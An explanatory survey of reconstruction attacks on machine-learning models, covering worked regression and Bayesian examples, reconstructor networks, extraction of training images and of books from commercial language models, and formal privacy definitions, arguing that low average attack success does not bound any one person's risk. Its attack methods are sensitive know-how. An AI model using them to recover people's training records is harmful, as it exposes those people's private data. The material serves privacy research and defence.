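# Reconstruction attacks on machine-learning models: why low average success does not protect each individual

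## What a reconstruction attack is and how one recovers a training record

A reconstruction attack uses a machine-learning model to recover all or part of a record from the model's training data, either exactly or within a stated error. A training record is the data about one person, or one item of it, used in training, such as a row in a hospital table, a photograph or a passage of text. The attacker is whoever tries to learn about the training data from the model, and the target is the record or person they are after. Organisations train models on medical, financial and biometric records, then publish the model or sell access to it while keeping the records private. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) observe in their survey *SoK* that model owners tend to assume a released model will not leak its training data.

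Researchers usually report the risk as an average success rate, taken over many people, possible records or training runs. Someone whose data went into the model has more reason to care about the individual success rate, which is the attack's chance of succeeding against that one person. The two rates can differ greatly. This matters in law as well as in engineering, because the test under European data-protection rules is whether anyone can identify an individual, and an average is not enough to determine that.

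### What a trained model keeps of its records

A trained model is a function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes the features of a record, such as the pixels of an image or the values in a row of a table, and returns a prediction. A straight line through some points has two parameters, a slope and an intercept, while a small image classifier has tens of thousands and a large language model has billions. To train a model, the developer runs a procedure that compares its predictions with the right answers in the training records, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the total error, and repeats. The model still works if the developer then deletes every record, but its parameters were set using those records.

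But the parameters still carry traces of the records. During training, each record pulls the parameters towards values that fit it better, and training ends roughly where these pulls cancel out. Leaving out one of thousands of records that pull the same way changes almost nothing, but a record unlike the others pulls in a different direction and may have a detectable effect on the final parameters.

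Wen and colleagues measure memorisation with a score from Feldman. A record's score is the probability that a model trained on all the records gets it right, minus the probability that a model trained on all the others does. If a classifier labels a photograph correctly 95% of the time when trained with it and 20% of the time when trained without it, the photograph's score is 0.75. For a classifier trained on celebrity photographs, they report a score of 1.0 with 1,000 training images and 0.30 with 20,000. So more data reduces memorisation but doesn't eliminate it. They also note that high accuracy may require some memorisation, in which case a developer couldn't remove it all without making the model less accurate.

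### What an attacker may have

An attacker with black-box access can only send queries to a model and read the answers, as any customer of an online service can. An attacker with white-box access has the model's parameters, because the developer published them or shipped the model in a product that an engineer can take apart. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) argue in their survey *SoK* that these two categories are too coarse. Some services return an explanation with each prediction, such as a list of how strongly each input feature pushed the result up or down. If the model is linear, one such explanation gives the attacker every weight, yet the attack is still classed as black-box.

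Attackers also differ in the data they hold. One may know nothing about the training records, another may know roughly what they look like (photographs of faces, say), and a third may have a sample from the same source. Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, study an informed attacker who has the model's parameters and knows the training method and every training record except the target. They concede that this attacker is unrealistic, but study it because a defence that holds against it also holds against any attacker who knows less, and because differential privacy, the main mathematical guarantee in this field, implicitly assumes the same attacker.

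### Reconstruction and its neighbours

Membership inference is a weaker attack that tries to determine whether a record the attacker already holds was in the training data. That yes-or-no answer can do a lot of harm. If a developer trained a model only on a cancer clinic's patients, for example, learning that a patient's record was in the training data reveals their diagnosis. An important measure of the attack is its false-positive rate, the share of records outside the training data that it wrongly identifies as part of it.

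Reconstruction is harder than membership inference because the attacker starts without a candidate record. In principle, an attacker could run a membership test on every possible record and keep those it accepts, but most of these would usually be false positives. Suppose a list of a million candidates contains 100 training records, and the test accepts all 100 with a false-positive rate of 1%. It will also accept about 10,000 records that were not in the training data.

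In 2025 Wen and colleagues knew of nobody who had used membership inference in this way, and thought it required assumptions that were too strong. Levi (2026) has since proved, in *A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners*, that the idea works in one theoretical setting. If a membership test for a model with n training records has a false-positive rate that shrinks in proportion to 1/n², then there is an algorithm that with high probability outputs only true training records, and that recovers on average at least a fixed fraction of the number the test would identify. The result holds for any learning algorithm, but it assumes that the attacker designs the family of distributions the data comes from, so the theorem doesn't show how exposed a hospital's own model is.

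Conversely, an attacker who can reconstruct a record accurately can easily tell which of two candidates was in the training data by picking the one closer to the reconstruction.

In attribute inference, the attacker knows part of a record and infers the rest. For example, they might know someone's age, postcode and medication and want a test result. Oksuz and colleagues treat this as a partial form of inversion, while Balle and colleagues treat it as reconstruction by an attacker with side knowledge of the target. Attribute inference matters in practice because few attackers know nothing about their target.

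Another family of attacks can look like reconstruction without exposing anyone. In the oldest version of model inversion, the attacker picks a class, such as "cat", starts from an arbitrary image, and adjusts the pixels until the classifier gives that class a high probability. Some researchers argue that this can only produce a representative of the class. *On Reconstructing Training Data From Bayesian Posteriors and Trained Models* (2025) gives the example of a classifier trained on cats and dogs, from which an attacker obtains pictures of cats and dogs that don't match any training image. The attacker learns what sort of data to expect but nothing about any particular animal.

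The benchmark by Wen and colleagues supports this. They ran ten attacks on image classifiers, and none reconstructed a training image exactly. They also measured coverage, the share of training images that were the closest match to at least one output. For the oldest attack, coverage fell from 54% with 2,000 training images to 10% with 20,000. They interpret such declines as a sign that current attacks mostly pick up general information about the data set. Balle and colleagues point out that face recognition is an exception, because each class is one person and a typical member of the class is therefore a likeness of that person.

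A reconstruction attack should be judged against a baseline, which is how often the attacker would succeed without seeing the model. If 90% of a population does not have some disease, an attacker who always answers "no" is right 90% of the time without learning anything from the model. Balle and colleagues define the baseline as the probability that the attacker's best single guess is close enough to the target to count as a success, given what the attacker already believes about the target and how small the error must be. The formal bounds on reconstruction start from this number.

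### Recovering a missing record from a fitted line

Linear regression shows how an attack works using only school arithmetic. Suppose a developer fits a straight line to three records, each with an input x and an outcome y, and publishes the line y = 0.5 + 0.5x. An informed attacker knows two of the records, (0, 0) and (1, 2), and wants to recover the third.

The residual of a record is its true y minus the y that the line predicts. The usual fitting method, least squares, picks the line with the smallest sum of squared residuals, and at that optimum two things hold. The residuals sum to zero; otherwise the developer could improve the fit by moving the whole line up or down. The residuals multiplied by their x values also sum to zero, because otherwise tilting the line would improve the fit. The attacker uses both facts:

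1. At x = 0 the line predicts 0.5 and the truth is 0, so the residual is −0.5. At x = 1 the line predicts 1 and the truth is 2, so the residual is 1.
2. The known residuals sum to 0.5. All three must sum to zero, so the missing residual is −0.5.
3. The known residuals times their x values give 0 × (−0.5) + 1 × 1 = 1. The missing record must contribute −1, so −0.5 × x = −1 and x = 2.
4. At x = 2 the line predicts 1.5. Adding the residual of −0.5 gives y = 1.

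The attacker recovers the missing record, (2, 1), exactly, without needing any prior idea of what it might be. Balle and colleagues prove that the same approach works for a broad class of models that includes logistic regression, and for records with any number of features, as long as the model has an intercept. The intercept's equation gives the missing residual, and each feature's equation then gives that feature's value. The attack still works when developers add a penalty on large coefficients, as many do, because the penalty only adds a known term to each sum.

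The attack works equally well whether or not the model overfits. A model that generalises well can still reveal individual records, although people often assume otherwise. A large training set does not prevent the attack either. With a million known records, the attacker has longer sums to compute but still solves the same two equations.

The attack fails if the missing record lies exactly on the line. Its residual is then zero, and the equation in step 3 becomes 0 × x = 0, which any x satisfies, so the attacker learns only that the record is somewhere on the line. The attack also fails if two records are missing, because there are then four unknowns and still two equations.

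Imperfect optimisation also causes errors, though more subtly. If training stops short of the optimum, the two sums equal small values unknown to the attacker instead of zero. Noise in the published coefficients has the same effect, and the resulting error can be large. If the developer had published an intercept of 0.6 instead of 0.5, the four steps would have given (3, 1.8). The error depends on the missing record's residual, because the attacker divides by it to find x. The attacker can therefore recover a record far from the line despite noise that would ruin the reconstruction of a record close to it. Even in this toy case, the people in one data set are not equally exposed.

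### Reconstructor networks

A neural network generally has no such system of equations to solve. Training can end at many different parameter values, and it usually starts from random parameters and uses random batches of records at each step. An informed attacker could in theory try every possible record, train a model on the known records plus each candidate, and see which result matches the released model. If the only unknown is a field with twenty possible values, and the attacker can reproduce the training, this takes twenty training runs. An image has far too many possible values for this to work.

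Balle and colleagues instead trained a second neural network, which they call a reconstructor network, to reconstruct the record from the model's parameters. The attacker gathers images of roughly the right kind and, for each one, trains a copy of the classifier on the known records plus that image. This yields thousands of pairs, each a set of parameters and the image that helped produce it. The attacker trains the reconstructor network on these pairs, then gives it the real model's parameters, and it outputs an image.

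They tested this on two standard collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). The classifiers were tiny, with about 8,000 parameters for MNIST and 55,000 for CIFAR-10. By default, the attacker knew 10,000 other training records for MNIST and 5,000 for CIFAR-10. For each collection they trained 1,000 classifiers, each with a different target, and averaged the results. They measured error as the mean squared difference between the pixels of the reconstruction and those of the target. An attack succeeded if its average error was lower than that of the nearest image the attacker already had. This is a sensible test because a reconstruction with lower error must contain something that came from the model.

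| Setting | Average error, MNIST | Average error, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest image the attacker already had | 0.0232 | 0.0291 |
| Standard attack, using the parameters | 0.0089 | 0.0049 |
| Attacker sees only the classifier's output scores | 0.0110 | 0.0198 |
| Classifier built from ReLU units | 0.0182 | 0.0324 |
| Attacker does not know the starting parameters | 0.0695 | 0.0931 |

The standard attack's error was lower than the nearest image's by a factor of about 2.6 on the digits and almost 6 on the photographs. When Balle and colleagues increased the number of known CIFAR-10 images tenfold to 50,000, the error did not rise (it was 0.0039), so the additional images did not protect the target record. The attack worked even though the classifiers were hardly overfitted. On the digits, query access worked nearly as well as having the parameters, which weakens the idea that developers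 are safe if they offer a model only through an online interface.

Two changes did stop the attack. ReLU units, a very common building block that outputs zero for any negative input, defeated it on the photographs. Balle and colleagues found that with these units the target left more than 60% of the weights unchanged during training, and they suspect that the parameters therefore hold less information about it. The more serious obstacle was not knowing the random parameters that training started from. Without them, the attack failed completely on both collections, and a larger attempt on the digits, with five million pairs, did no better. Balle and colleagues suspect that reconstruction may be impossible in that situation, since even membership inference became very hard.

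An attacker can know the parameters that training started from in some real cases, such as when a developer takes a public model and trains it further. Still, these results assume an attacker with extraordinary knowledge and come from small classifiers with only about 40% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The method also scales badly, since attacking the 55,000-parameter classifier required a reconstructor network with 226 million parameters. The 2022 experiments showed that ordinary training can leave a recoverable image in the parameters, but left open whether a realistic attacker could recover it.

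### An attacker who knows none of the records

Maciazek and Allison (2025), in *Vulnerability of Transfer-Learned Neural Networks to Data Reconstruction Attacks in Small-Data Regime*, dropped the least realistic assumptions. Their attacker has the model's parameters and knows the training method, the size of the training set and the general distribution the records come from. The attacker does not know any training record or the random starting parameters.

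This is feasible because the target is a classifier built by transfer learning. In transfer learning, a developer takes a large network already trained on a big public data set, freezes almost all of it, replaces the last layer or two, and trains only the new part on a small data set. This method is common when data is scarce, and scarce data is often sensitive. Maciazek and Allison used three such classifiers: one for digits, one for the CIFAR-10 photographs, and one that recognises the face of a single person from the CelebA collection of celebrity pictures. The small data sets held between 10 and 40 images. For the face recogniser with 10 images, one showed that person and nine showed other people.

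The attack uses the 2022 method on a larger scale. The attacker draws a small random training set from a similar source, trains the new layers on it, stores the result, and repeats this 2.56 million times. Each run is quick because so little of the network is trained. The attacker then trains a reconstructor network on the stored results, which takes up to 72 hours on a single consumer graphics card. For the digits and the photographs, the attacker also gives the reconstructor the class of the image to produce.

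Maciazek and Allison counted a reconstruction as a match if its distance to some training image was below a threshold, set at the typical distance between an image and its nearest neighbour in the collection. They pointed out that an attack can produce matches by chance, which earlier work had mostly neglected. If an attack ignores the model and always returns the same picture, and that picture is close enough to match 5% of all images, it has a 40% chance of matching at least one image in a training set of 10. The chance rises to 87% for a set of 40 and approaches 100% as the set grows, though the attacker learns nothing. They therefore also report a reconstruction false-positive rate, which is how often the attack's output matches a training set that the model never saw.

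| Classifier | Matches, 10 images | False positives, 10 images | Matches at 1% false positives, 10 images | Matches at 1% false positives, 40 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 63.6% | 1.8% | 43.1% | 5.2% |
| Photographs | 38.8% | 6.3% | 21.7% | 4.5% |
| Faces | 44.1% | 0.3% | 38.5% | 4.3% |

The results for 10 images are strong evidence of real leakage. With the face recogniser, the output matched a training image 44% of the time, against 0.3% for coincidence. With 40 images, the attack is only four or five times better than chance at the strict threshold. Maciazek and Allison say the success rate falls because, with more images, the reconstructor network can score well more easily by producing a generic member of the class. This fits the earlier distinction between a record and a typical class member. With 10 images in 10 classes, each class contains one image, so whatever the classifier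 has learned about the class comes from that image. With four images per class, a typical class member can differ from every training image.

The attack was fairly robust otherwise. It worked after one pass through the training data and after 512. It worked less well when the attacker prepared it on CIFAR-100, a related collection with different classes (17.1% matches and 4.4% false positives on the photographs). The attack no longer failed when the attacker didn't know the starting parameters, although drawing them from a wider random range weakened it and eventually destroyed it, along with much of the classifier's accuracy. The result plausibly differs from 2022 because here the random part is a small layer with starting values close to zero, and everything beneath it is public. Training with differential privacy also blocked the attack, but it lowered accuracy by over 30 percentage points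 with 10 images and slightly more than 10 points with 40.

Data sets this small are less unusual than they sound. Maciazek and Allison point out that developers with very unbalanced data, such as data on a rare disease or a rare type of fraud, often cut down the common class to match the rare one, and may end up with tens of examples in total. Their results do not show that the same attack would work on a classifier trained from scratch on thousands of records.

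An attacker who has the parameters but no records can also use the kind of balance seen in the regression example. In certain two-class networks, if training runs long enough, the final parameters satisfy equations that tie them to the training records. *No Prior, No Leakage* (2025) analyses an attack by Haim and colleagues that searches for a set of images satisfying those equations. The attacker does not need any training images or even their number. The true training set satisfies the equations, but satisfying them does not by itself prove that a candidate set is the true one. Maciazek and Allison add that this type of attack requires very long training at low learning rates, and that a little noise disrupts it.

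### Extracting text and images from generative models

Generative models, which produce text or images, are easier to attack in one respect, because the attacker can ask for the data directly. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, each time picking a likely continuation of the text so far. If the model memorized a passage strongly enough in training, the most likely continuation of the passage's opening is the rest of it. The standard test gives the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage known to be in its training data and checks whether it produces the other 50 word for word.

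Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried this with whole books on commercial systems. They gave each system the opening of a book, asked for an exact continuation, and then repeatedly asked for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with these direct requests, and in single runs reproduced 76.8% and 70.3% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* nearly word for word. Most of the experiments on other books recovered 10% or less, even though the team mainly chose books that earlier work had found to be heavily memorised. A famous novel is not a private record, so the result is best read as proof that the method works on widely used systems.

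Text extraction also needs a baseline, because a model may produce a passage that was not in its training data if the passage is predictable enough. In tests on Meta's Llama models, *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) uses a 2025 book, published after the models' training cutoff, as a control. The paper notes that this control is imperfect, because a new book may quote older texts that were in the training data.

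Most recent image generators have been diffusion models. *Finding DoRI* (2025) explains that the developer adds random noise to training images and trains the model to predict the noise; to make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step. There is no opening passage for the model to continue, so an attacker has to generate many images and look for copies. *Quantifying the Ease of Reproducing Training Data in Unconditional Diffusion Models* (2025) describes how Carlini and colleagues did this in 2023, generating about a million images from 16 models trained on CIFAR-10 and comparing each one with every training image. They counted an output as a copy if it was much closer to one training image than to that image's neighbours, and found 1,280 memorised images.

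Some newer image generators build an image token by token, as a language model builds a sentence, so an attacker can again supply an opening and let the model continue. In *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models*, Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) gave such models part of a training image to complete. They extracted 698 training images from the most exposed model with 5,000 generations, whereas an earlier attack on a diffusion model had needed 175 million generations to find 50. They extracted only 36 and 5 from two other models of this type, so the model's design matters a good deal. The attacker must already have part of the image, which makes this closer to attribute inference than to reconstruction from nothing. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the researchers could also recognise the copies only because they had the training images to compare them with, which an attacker normally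 doesn't.

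## The best possible attacker, and what its success rate averages over

A failed attack is weak evidence that a model is safe, because a better attack may exist. In *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023) trained image classifiers with random noise added at each step and attacked them with the reconstructor networks described above. They then tried an attack that also used the gradients, the adjustments each training step makes to the parameters. When the noise was light, the second attack's error was lower by orders of magnitude. The second attacker had more information, but a developer who had run only the older attack could not have known how much of the protection came from the noise and how much from the attack's weakness. Swanberg, Annamalai and colleagues (2025) write in *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds*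 that attacks only establish lower bounds on what leaks.

Researchers ask how well the best possible attacker could do. If that attacker succeeds at most 5% of the time, no attacker with the same information or less can exceed 5%.

### How the best attacker guesses

The best attacker starts with a prior, which gives a probability to each possible value of the target. After seeing the model, the attacker updates those probabilities and outputs the guess most likely to fall within the allowed error of the target.

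Suppose an informed attacker lacks only one patient's diagnosis, which is A, B or C. Training is random but can produce only three different models. The table gives the prior probability of each diagnosis and the chance of each model given that diagnosis.

| Diagnosis | Prior | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| B | 30% | 20% | 70% | 10% |
| C | 20% | 10% | 10% | 80% |

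If the developer releases model 3, the attacker compares the probabilities of each diagnosis occurring together with that model. The probability is 50% × 20% = 10% for A, 3% for B and 16% for C, so the best guess is C. The same calculation gives A for model 1 and B for model 2. Overall, the attacker is right 30% + 21% + 16% = 67% of the time, compared with 50% for someone who always guesses A without seeing the model.

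When the attacker only has to come close, the best guess may not be the most likely value. If a target is 30 years old with probability 10%, and 51, 52 or 53 with probability 8% each, an attacker who is allowed an error of one year should guess 52, which succeeds 24% of the time. Balle and colleagues note that such an attacker gains nothing by randomising the guess, and that starting from a wrong prior can only weaken the attack.

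Nobody can fill in a table like this one for a real neural network, but Hayes and colleagues came close in a restricted setting. Their attacker has a list of ten images, knows that one of them is the target, and sees the noisy gradients from training. The attacker subtracts the contribution of every known record, computes the gradients each candidate would have produced, and picks the candidate whose gradients best align with the remainder. A blind guess succeeds 10% of the time. For one digit classifier, they calculated that no attacker could exceed about 35%, and their attack reached about 32%, which leaves little room for a better one. The gap between the bound and the attack widened with longer lists and less noise.

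### Reconstruction robustness

Balle and colleagues turned the best attacker's success rate into a definition. A training procedure M is reconstruction robust, with parameters η and γ, if for every set of other records and every attack R

P[ℓ(z, R(θ)) ≤ η] ≤ γ

The symbols mean the following:

- z is the target record, which comes at random from the prior π.
- θ is the model that M produces from the other records plus z.
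- R(θ) is the attacker's guess after seeing the model. The attacker also knows π, M and the other records.
- ℓ measures the error between the target and the guess, and η is the largest error that still counts as a success.
- γ is the ceiling on the probability of success.

The baseline from the previous section is written κ, the largest value of P[ℓ(z, z₀) ≤ η] that any fixed guess z₀ can achieve. If the attacker wants the four digits of a licence plate and all 10,000 combinations are equally likely to them, κ is 1 in 10,000. A larger error allowance raises κ. For an age spread evenly over 50 possible years, κ is 2% for an exact match and 10% if the guess may be two years out. A γ of 10% would be alarming for the licence plate but would only match the baseline for an age guessed to within two years. *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential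 Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2025) therefore also reports success minus baseline.

Balle and colleagues call the choice of ℓ and η a policy question and say it should reflect the smallest leak that would significantly harm the person.

The bound γ must hold for the worst possible set of other records and the strongest attack. But because the target is random, γ limits only the attacker's average success over everyone the target might have been. In the diagnosis example, the attacker succeeds against 60% of patients with A, 70% with B and 80% with C. The 67% is the mean of these figures weighted by the prior, and no patient faces exactly that risk.

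The best attacker is also only the best on average, so its success rate can be a poor guide to the risk of someone unusual. If the table stays the same but C is rare, with priors of 60%, 35% and 5%, A becomes the better guess when model 3 appears, and the best attacker never guesses C. This attacker is right 72.5% of the time but never about a patient with C. Another attacker, who still guesses C on seeing model 3, is right only 64.5% of the time, barely above the 60% baseline, yet identifies 80% of patients with C.

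### Four averages in one percentage

Published success rates and error figures mix several averages, often without saying which ones.

The most familiar average is over people in the data set. If an attacker can fully reconstruct the records of 10 of the 1,000 patients a model was trained on, and learns nothing about the other 990, the average success rate is 1%. It would also be 1% if every patient had a 1% chance of exposure. Wen and colleagues treat reconstruction as an attack on a whole data set. A score for the whole set measures how much of it was reconstructed but not whose records were exposed, so they also propose scores for individual images.

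The success rate also averages over the possible targets under a prior, which are the people who might have been in the data, though usually only one of them was. Suppose there are 100 equally likely candidates. Any of the first 99 would lead to the same model, while the hundredth would leave an unmistakable trace. The best attacker names the hundredth when the trace is there and otherwise guesses one of the other 99. It succeeds 2% of the time, against a baseline of 1%, even though the hundredth person has no protection.

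Guarantees about average error can also hide accurate reconstructions of individuals. Bourne and Allison (2026), in *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features*, calculate a floor for the average error of any possible attack on a model trained with noise, expressed as a fraction of the error of the best blind guess. A ratio of 1 means the model was no help to the attacker. For a classifier trained on the CelebA face photographs with fairly light noise, the floor was 0.51. This does not mean that every face stays at least half hidden. Suppose an attacker recovers one typical face in ten perfectly and does no better than a blind guess on the others. Because the ratio uses the square root of the mean squared error, this attacker's ratio is √0.9, or about 0.95, well above the floor. Bourne and Allison note that individual targets can fall below the floor and that the guarantee does not rule out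 better reconstruction of particular records or groups.

Some success rates also average over data sets and training runs. Cummings, Hod and colleagues (2024) construct an extreme case in *Attaxonomy*. Their procedure publishes one record in full if all the others consist entirely of zeros, and otherwise publishes nothing. With three records of ten random bits each, it publishes a record only a few times in a million. Averaged over random data sets, the attacker's chance of matching a randomly chosen record is about 1 in 1,024, the same as a blind guess. But when two of the records are all zeros, the third person's record is certain to be exposed. The example is artificial, but rows of zeros are realistic, since most answers to yes-or-no questions about rare illnesses are "no".

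Reconstruction robustness also averages over training runs. If 1 in 100 runs on the same data would produce a model that reveals some patient's record, the patient's risk before training is 1%. The developer then publishes one model, which either reveals the record or doesn't. Balle and colleagues contrast reconstruction robustness with an earlier and stricter definition by Bhowmick and colleagues, which requires protection whichever model comes out. They explain that the usual methods of noisy training can't meet the stricter definition because they make a large leak improbable but not impossible. Swanberg and colleagues prove a bound for each released model, but only for the strictest form of differential privacy. They also replace κ with a baseline for the attacker's specific guess, which is the chance that a fresh record from the prior would match it. The baseline is therefore low when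 the attacker guesses an unusual record, whereas κ is set by the most common record whatever the guess.

The last average is over the parts of one record, and it can mislead in both directions. Suppose a record has 20 yes-or-no fields, coded 0 and 1. An attacker recovers the HIV status exactly and writes 0.5 in every other field. The mean squared error is 0.2375, against 0.25 for writing 0.5 everywhere, so the attack looks like a failure. Now suppose a photograph has 10,000 pixels, 100 of which show a licence plate. An attack copies everything except the plate and has a squared error of 0.25 on each plate pixel. Its mean squared error is 0.0025, lower than the 0.0049 that the 2022 attack achieved on CIFAR-10, but the one sensitive item is still secret.

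The remedy is to measure error on the part that matters. Hayes and colleagues define the prior over the plate's possible digits instead of over images. Bourne and Allison let the analyst choose which features count, such as one region of an image or one attribute. When they used a measure designed to match how people judge similarity, their floor for the same face classifier rose from 0.51 to 0.59, although the training and the attacker were unchanged.

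### An attacker who knows only the population

Few real attackers know every record but one. Cummings and colleagues developed a taxonomy to describe more ordinary attackers, which splits an attack into three roles. The crafter determines where the data set and the target come from, and whether to protect a single event, a person or a group. The attacker has some level of access to the output, some knowledge of the population and the data set, and a goal. The evaluator picks the baseline and the measure of success.

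Cummings and colleagues tried this on a real release, the artificial records that Israel's Ministry of Health published in February 2024. The records were modelled on about 166,000 births from 2014 and had six attributes each, including the mother's age and the baby's weight. They considered three attackers. A health organisation already holds complete records for its own members and might want the others. A chain of baby shops can infer a child's sex and birth date from purchases and might want to know how many children the mother has had. A "curious individual", such as a neighbour or a journalist, knows only the published statistics about the population.

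Nobody had studied the curious individual formally, so reconstruction robustness was adapted to fit. In the distributional version, all n records are drawn at random from a population. The attacker knows the population and sees the output, but knows none of the records, and makes a single guess. Because there is no designated target, success can be measured in two ways. In the average-target version, the guess succeeds if it is close enough to the record of a person picked at random from the data. In the easiest-target version, it succeeds if it is close enough to anyone's record in the data.

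The two versions need very different baselines. Suppose a combination of attributes occurs on average once in 166,000 births, and the attacker guesses it without looking at the release. The guess has a 1 in 166,000 chance of matching a randomly chosen record, but about a 63% chance of matching at least one record among 166,000. An attack with a reported success rate of 63% against the easiest target may therefore be no better than guessing, and Cummings and colleagues remark that critics made much the same objection to reconstruction attacks on the US census.

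They also prove that a procedure that is reconstruction robust with some γ satisfies the average-target version with the same γ. It satisfies the easiest-target version with n times γ, because the attacker has n people to match. For the birth data, this bound is meaningful only if γ is below 1 in 166,000. The converse does not hold, as the procedure that publishes a record surrounded by zeros shows. Scoring against the easiest target removes the average over people but not the average over data sets.

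### Whether one definition can cover every case

All these definitions compare the attacker with the best blind guess, and *Data Reconstruction* (Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) shows that this comparison can fail. Suppose each image in a data set is the Mona Lisa with probability one half, and otherwise a photograph of a random citizen. A set of ten images contains the Mona Lisa 99.9% of the time, so a blind attacker who names it has a 99.9% success rate. An attacker who recovers a citizen's private photograph every time scores 100%, which is barely higher, so the attack doesn't count as a problem under these definitions.

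An obvious fix is to count only guesses that would be unlikely to match a fresh data set from the same source, but this requires a threshold for "unlikely", and Cohen and colleagues find that the right threshold depends on the data. If the Mona Lisa appears in half of all data sets, the threshold must be below one half, or naming the painting would count as an attack. If the data are random bits and the attacker has to guess one of them, every guess matches a fresh data set half the time, so with a threshold below one half every system would count as safe.

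They conclude that a single definition of reconstruction may not exist, and leave the question open. Each definition they considered either includes cases that don't seem like reconstruction or misses cases that do. Instead, they ask more narrowly what guarantees that a system is protected and what proves that an attack has worked.

Their condition for protection makes the attacker its own baseline. Draw two data sets, S and T, independently from the same source, train the model on S only, and let the attacker produce a guess z from the model. The system is "Narcissus-resilient" if, for every attacker,

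P[z matches S] ≤ e^ε · P[z matches T] + δ

where ε and δ are small numbers that set the tolerance. An attacker who names the Mona Lisa does equally well on both sides and proves nothing. One who recovers a citizen's photograph succeeds on S and almost never on T, and so violates the condition. Depending on what counts as a match, the same inequality yields differential privacy or security against membership inference. It is still a statement about probabilities over random data sets, so when "matches" means a match with anyone in S, it has the same averages as the curious-individual definitions.

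An attack's success is defined for one fixed model and one fixed data set, without averaging. The definition uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string. A record counts as extracted if a short program can produce it using the model, but any program that produces it without the model must be much longer. If the attack takes 2,000 characters of code and the shortest program without the model takes 100,000, the extraction scores 1 − 2,000/100,000 = 0.98. A text that repeats "34" a thousand times never qualifies, because a one-line program can print it without the model.

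This test is limited because nobody can compute the shortest program. In practice, a researcher can run standard compression software on the record and check that the result is still much longer than the attack code. Cohen and colleagues warn that such checks can miss patterns, and that under a standard assumption in cryptography no efficient check avoids this problem. Many systems will also meet neither condition, leaving no proof of protection and no convincing attack.

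The attacker's prior knowledge also affects what should count as a reconstruction. In *Bayesian Perspective on Memorization and Reconstruction*, Kaplan, Mansour and colleagues (2025) describe a table of random bits in which each row is split into pairs of neighbouring bits. The published release shows only whether the two bits in each pair are equal. Anyone who holds a candidate row can check it against the release. With 1,000 rows of 100 bits, the chance that a random wrong row passes is below one in a trillion, so membership inference works almost perfectly. An attacker with no candidates can't guess noticeably more than half the bits of any row. But an attacker with a huge list that contains every true row among many decoys can use the release to pick out the whole table. Kaplan and colleagues ask whether that attacker extracted the rows or already had them, and they count a reconstruction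 only if the attacker knew little about the record beforehand. They stress that a system that passes their test may still leak sensitive facts about people, since the test only rules out the recovery of large parts of a record or data set.

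## Why a low average success rate does not bound one person's risk

Suppose a hospital trains a model on its patients' records and finds that the best attacker recovers 0.11% of them. It tells the patients that each of them has a risk of about 0.11%. For a patient named Berg, the argument has three premises:

1. On average, the best attacker recovers 0.11% of the patients' records.
2. Berg is one of the patients.
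3. No patient's risk is far above the average.

The hospital measured the first and can look up the second. It has no evidence for the third, and its measurement can't provide any, because very different sets of individual risks can have the same average.

For example, suppose there are 10,000 patients, and the attacker always recovers Berg's record but does no better than the 0.1% baseline for everyone else. The attacker then recovers 1 + 9.999 records on average, which is about 11, or 0.11%. The average would be the same if the model had raised every patient's risk from 0.1% to 0.11%. Published rates also average over possible targets, training runs and parts of a record, but averaging over people is enough to prevent a low rate from bounding one person's risk.

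### A procedure that exposes one person and passes the usual tests

Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) describe an extreme case, which they call "name and shame", in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*. The procedure picks one target in advance, then outputs 1 if the target's record is in the training data and 0 if it is not. This fully reveals the target's membership and nothing about anyone else's. They acknowledge that the procedure is useless as a machine-learning model, but it shows that the usual tests, which average attack success over many people, can miss the full exposure of one person's membership.

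In those tests, an evaluator takes a data set D, trains on a random half of it, and lets an attacker guess which records were in that half. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of training records that the attacker correctly identifies. Researchers often report it at a false-positive rate (FPR) of 0.1%, because an attacker who is confidently right about a few people is more dangerous than one who is slightly better than chance about everybody. This is a better measure than average accuracy, but it still pools all the records. For name and shame, Aerni and colleagues get

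TPR ≤ FPR + 1/|D|

where |D| is the number of records in the data set.

To see where the last term comes from, consider an attacker who names only the target, and only when the output is 1. This attacker never makes a false accusation. In half of the random splits, the target is in the training half and the attacker identifies one of |D|/2 training records, a rate of 2/|D|. In the other half, the rate is zero, so the average is 1/|D|. If the attacker also guesses at random about everyone else, the rates of correct identification and false accusation rise equally, so the gap between them stays the same.

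At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the true-positive rate is at most 0.2% with 1,000 records, 0.102% with 50,000 and 0.1001% with a million. An evaluator would conclude that the attack on the largest data set is no better than guessing. But the procedure treats the target the same way in all three cases, and scoring the attack on the target alone would give a true-positive rate of 100% and no false positives.

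This is why adding safe records improves the score. Each one enlarges the group that the evaluator averages over, without making the target any safer. A pooled score doesn't show whether the model memorises less or the group has just gained safe records. Aerni and colleagues point out that someone whose record leaks probably doesn't care whether the model also leaks 0.1% or 10% of the others. They found a less extreme version of the same pattern in ordinary image classifiers.

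### What an average does guarantee

An average does limit individual risks, though weakly. Let n be the number of people, a the average risk and t any level of risk. Then:

- the share of people with a risk of t or more is at most a/t;
- no person's risk is more than n × a.

Both follow because the individual risks add up to n × a. If m people each have a risk of at least t, they account for at least m × t of that total, so m can't exceed n × a/t. And since no risk is negative, one person's risk can't exceed the total.

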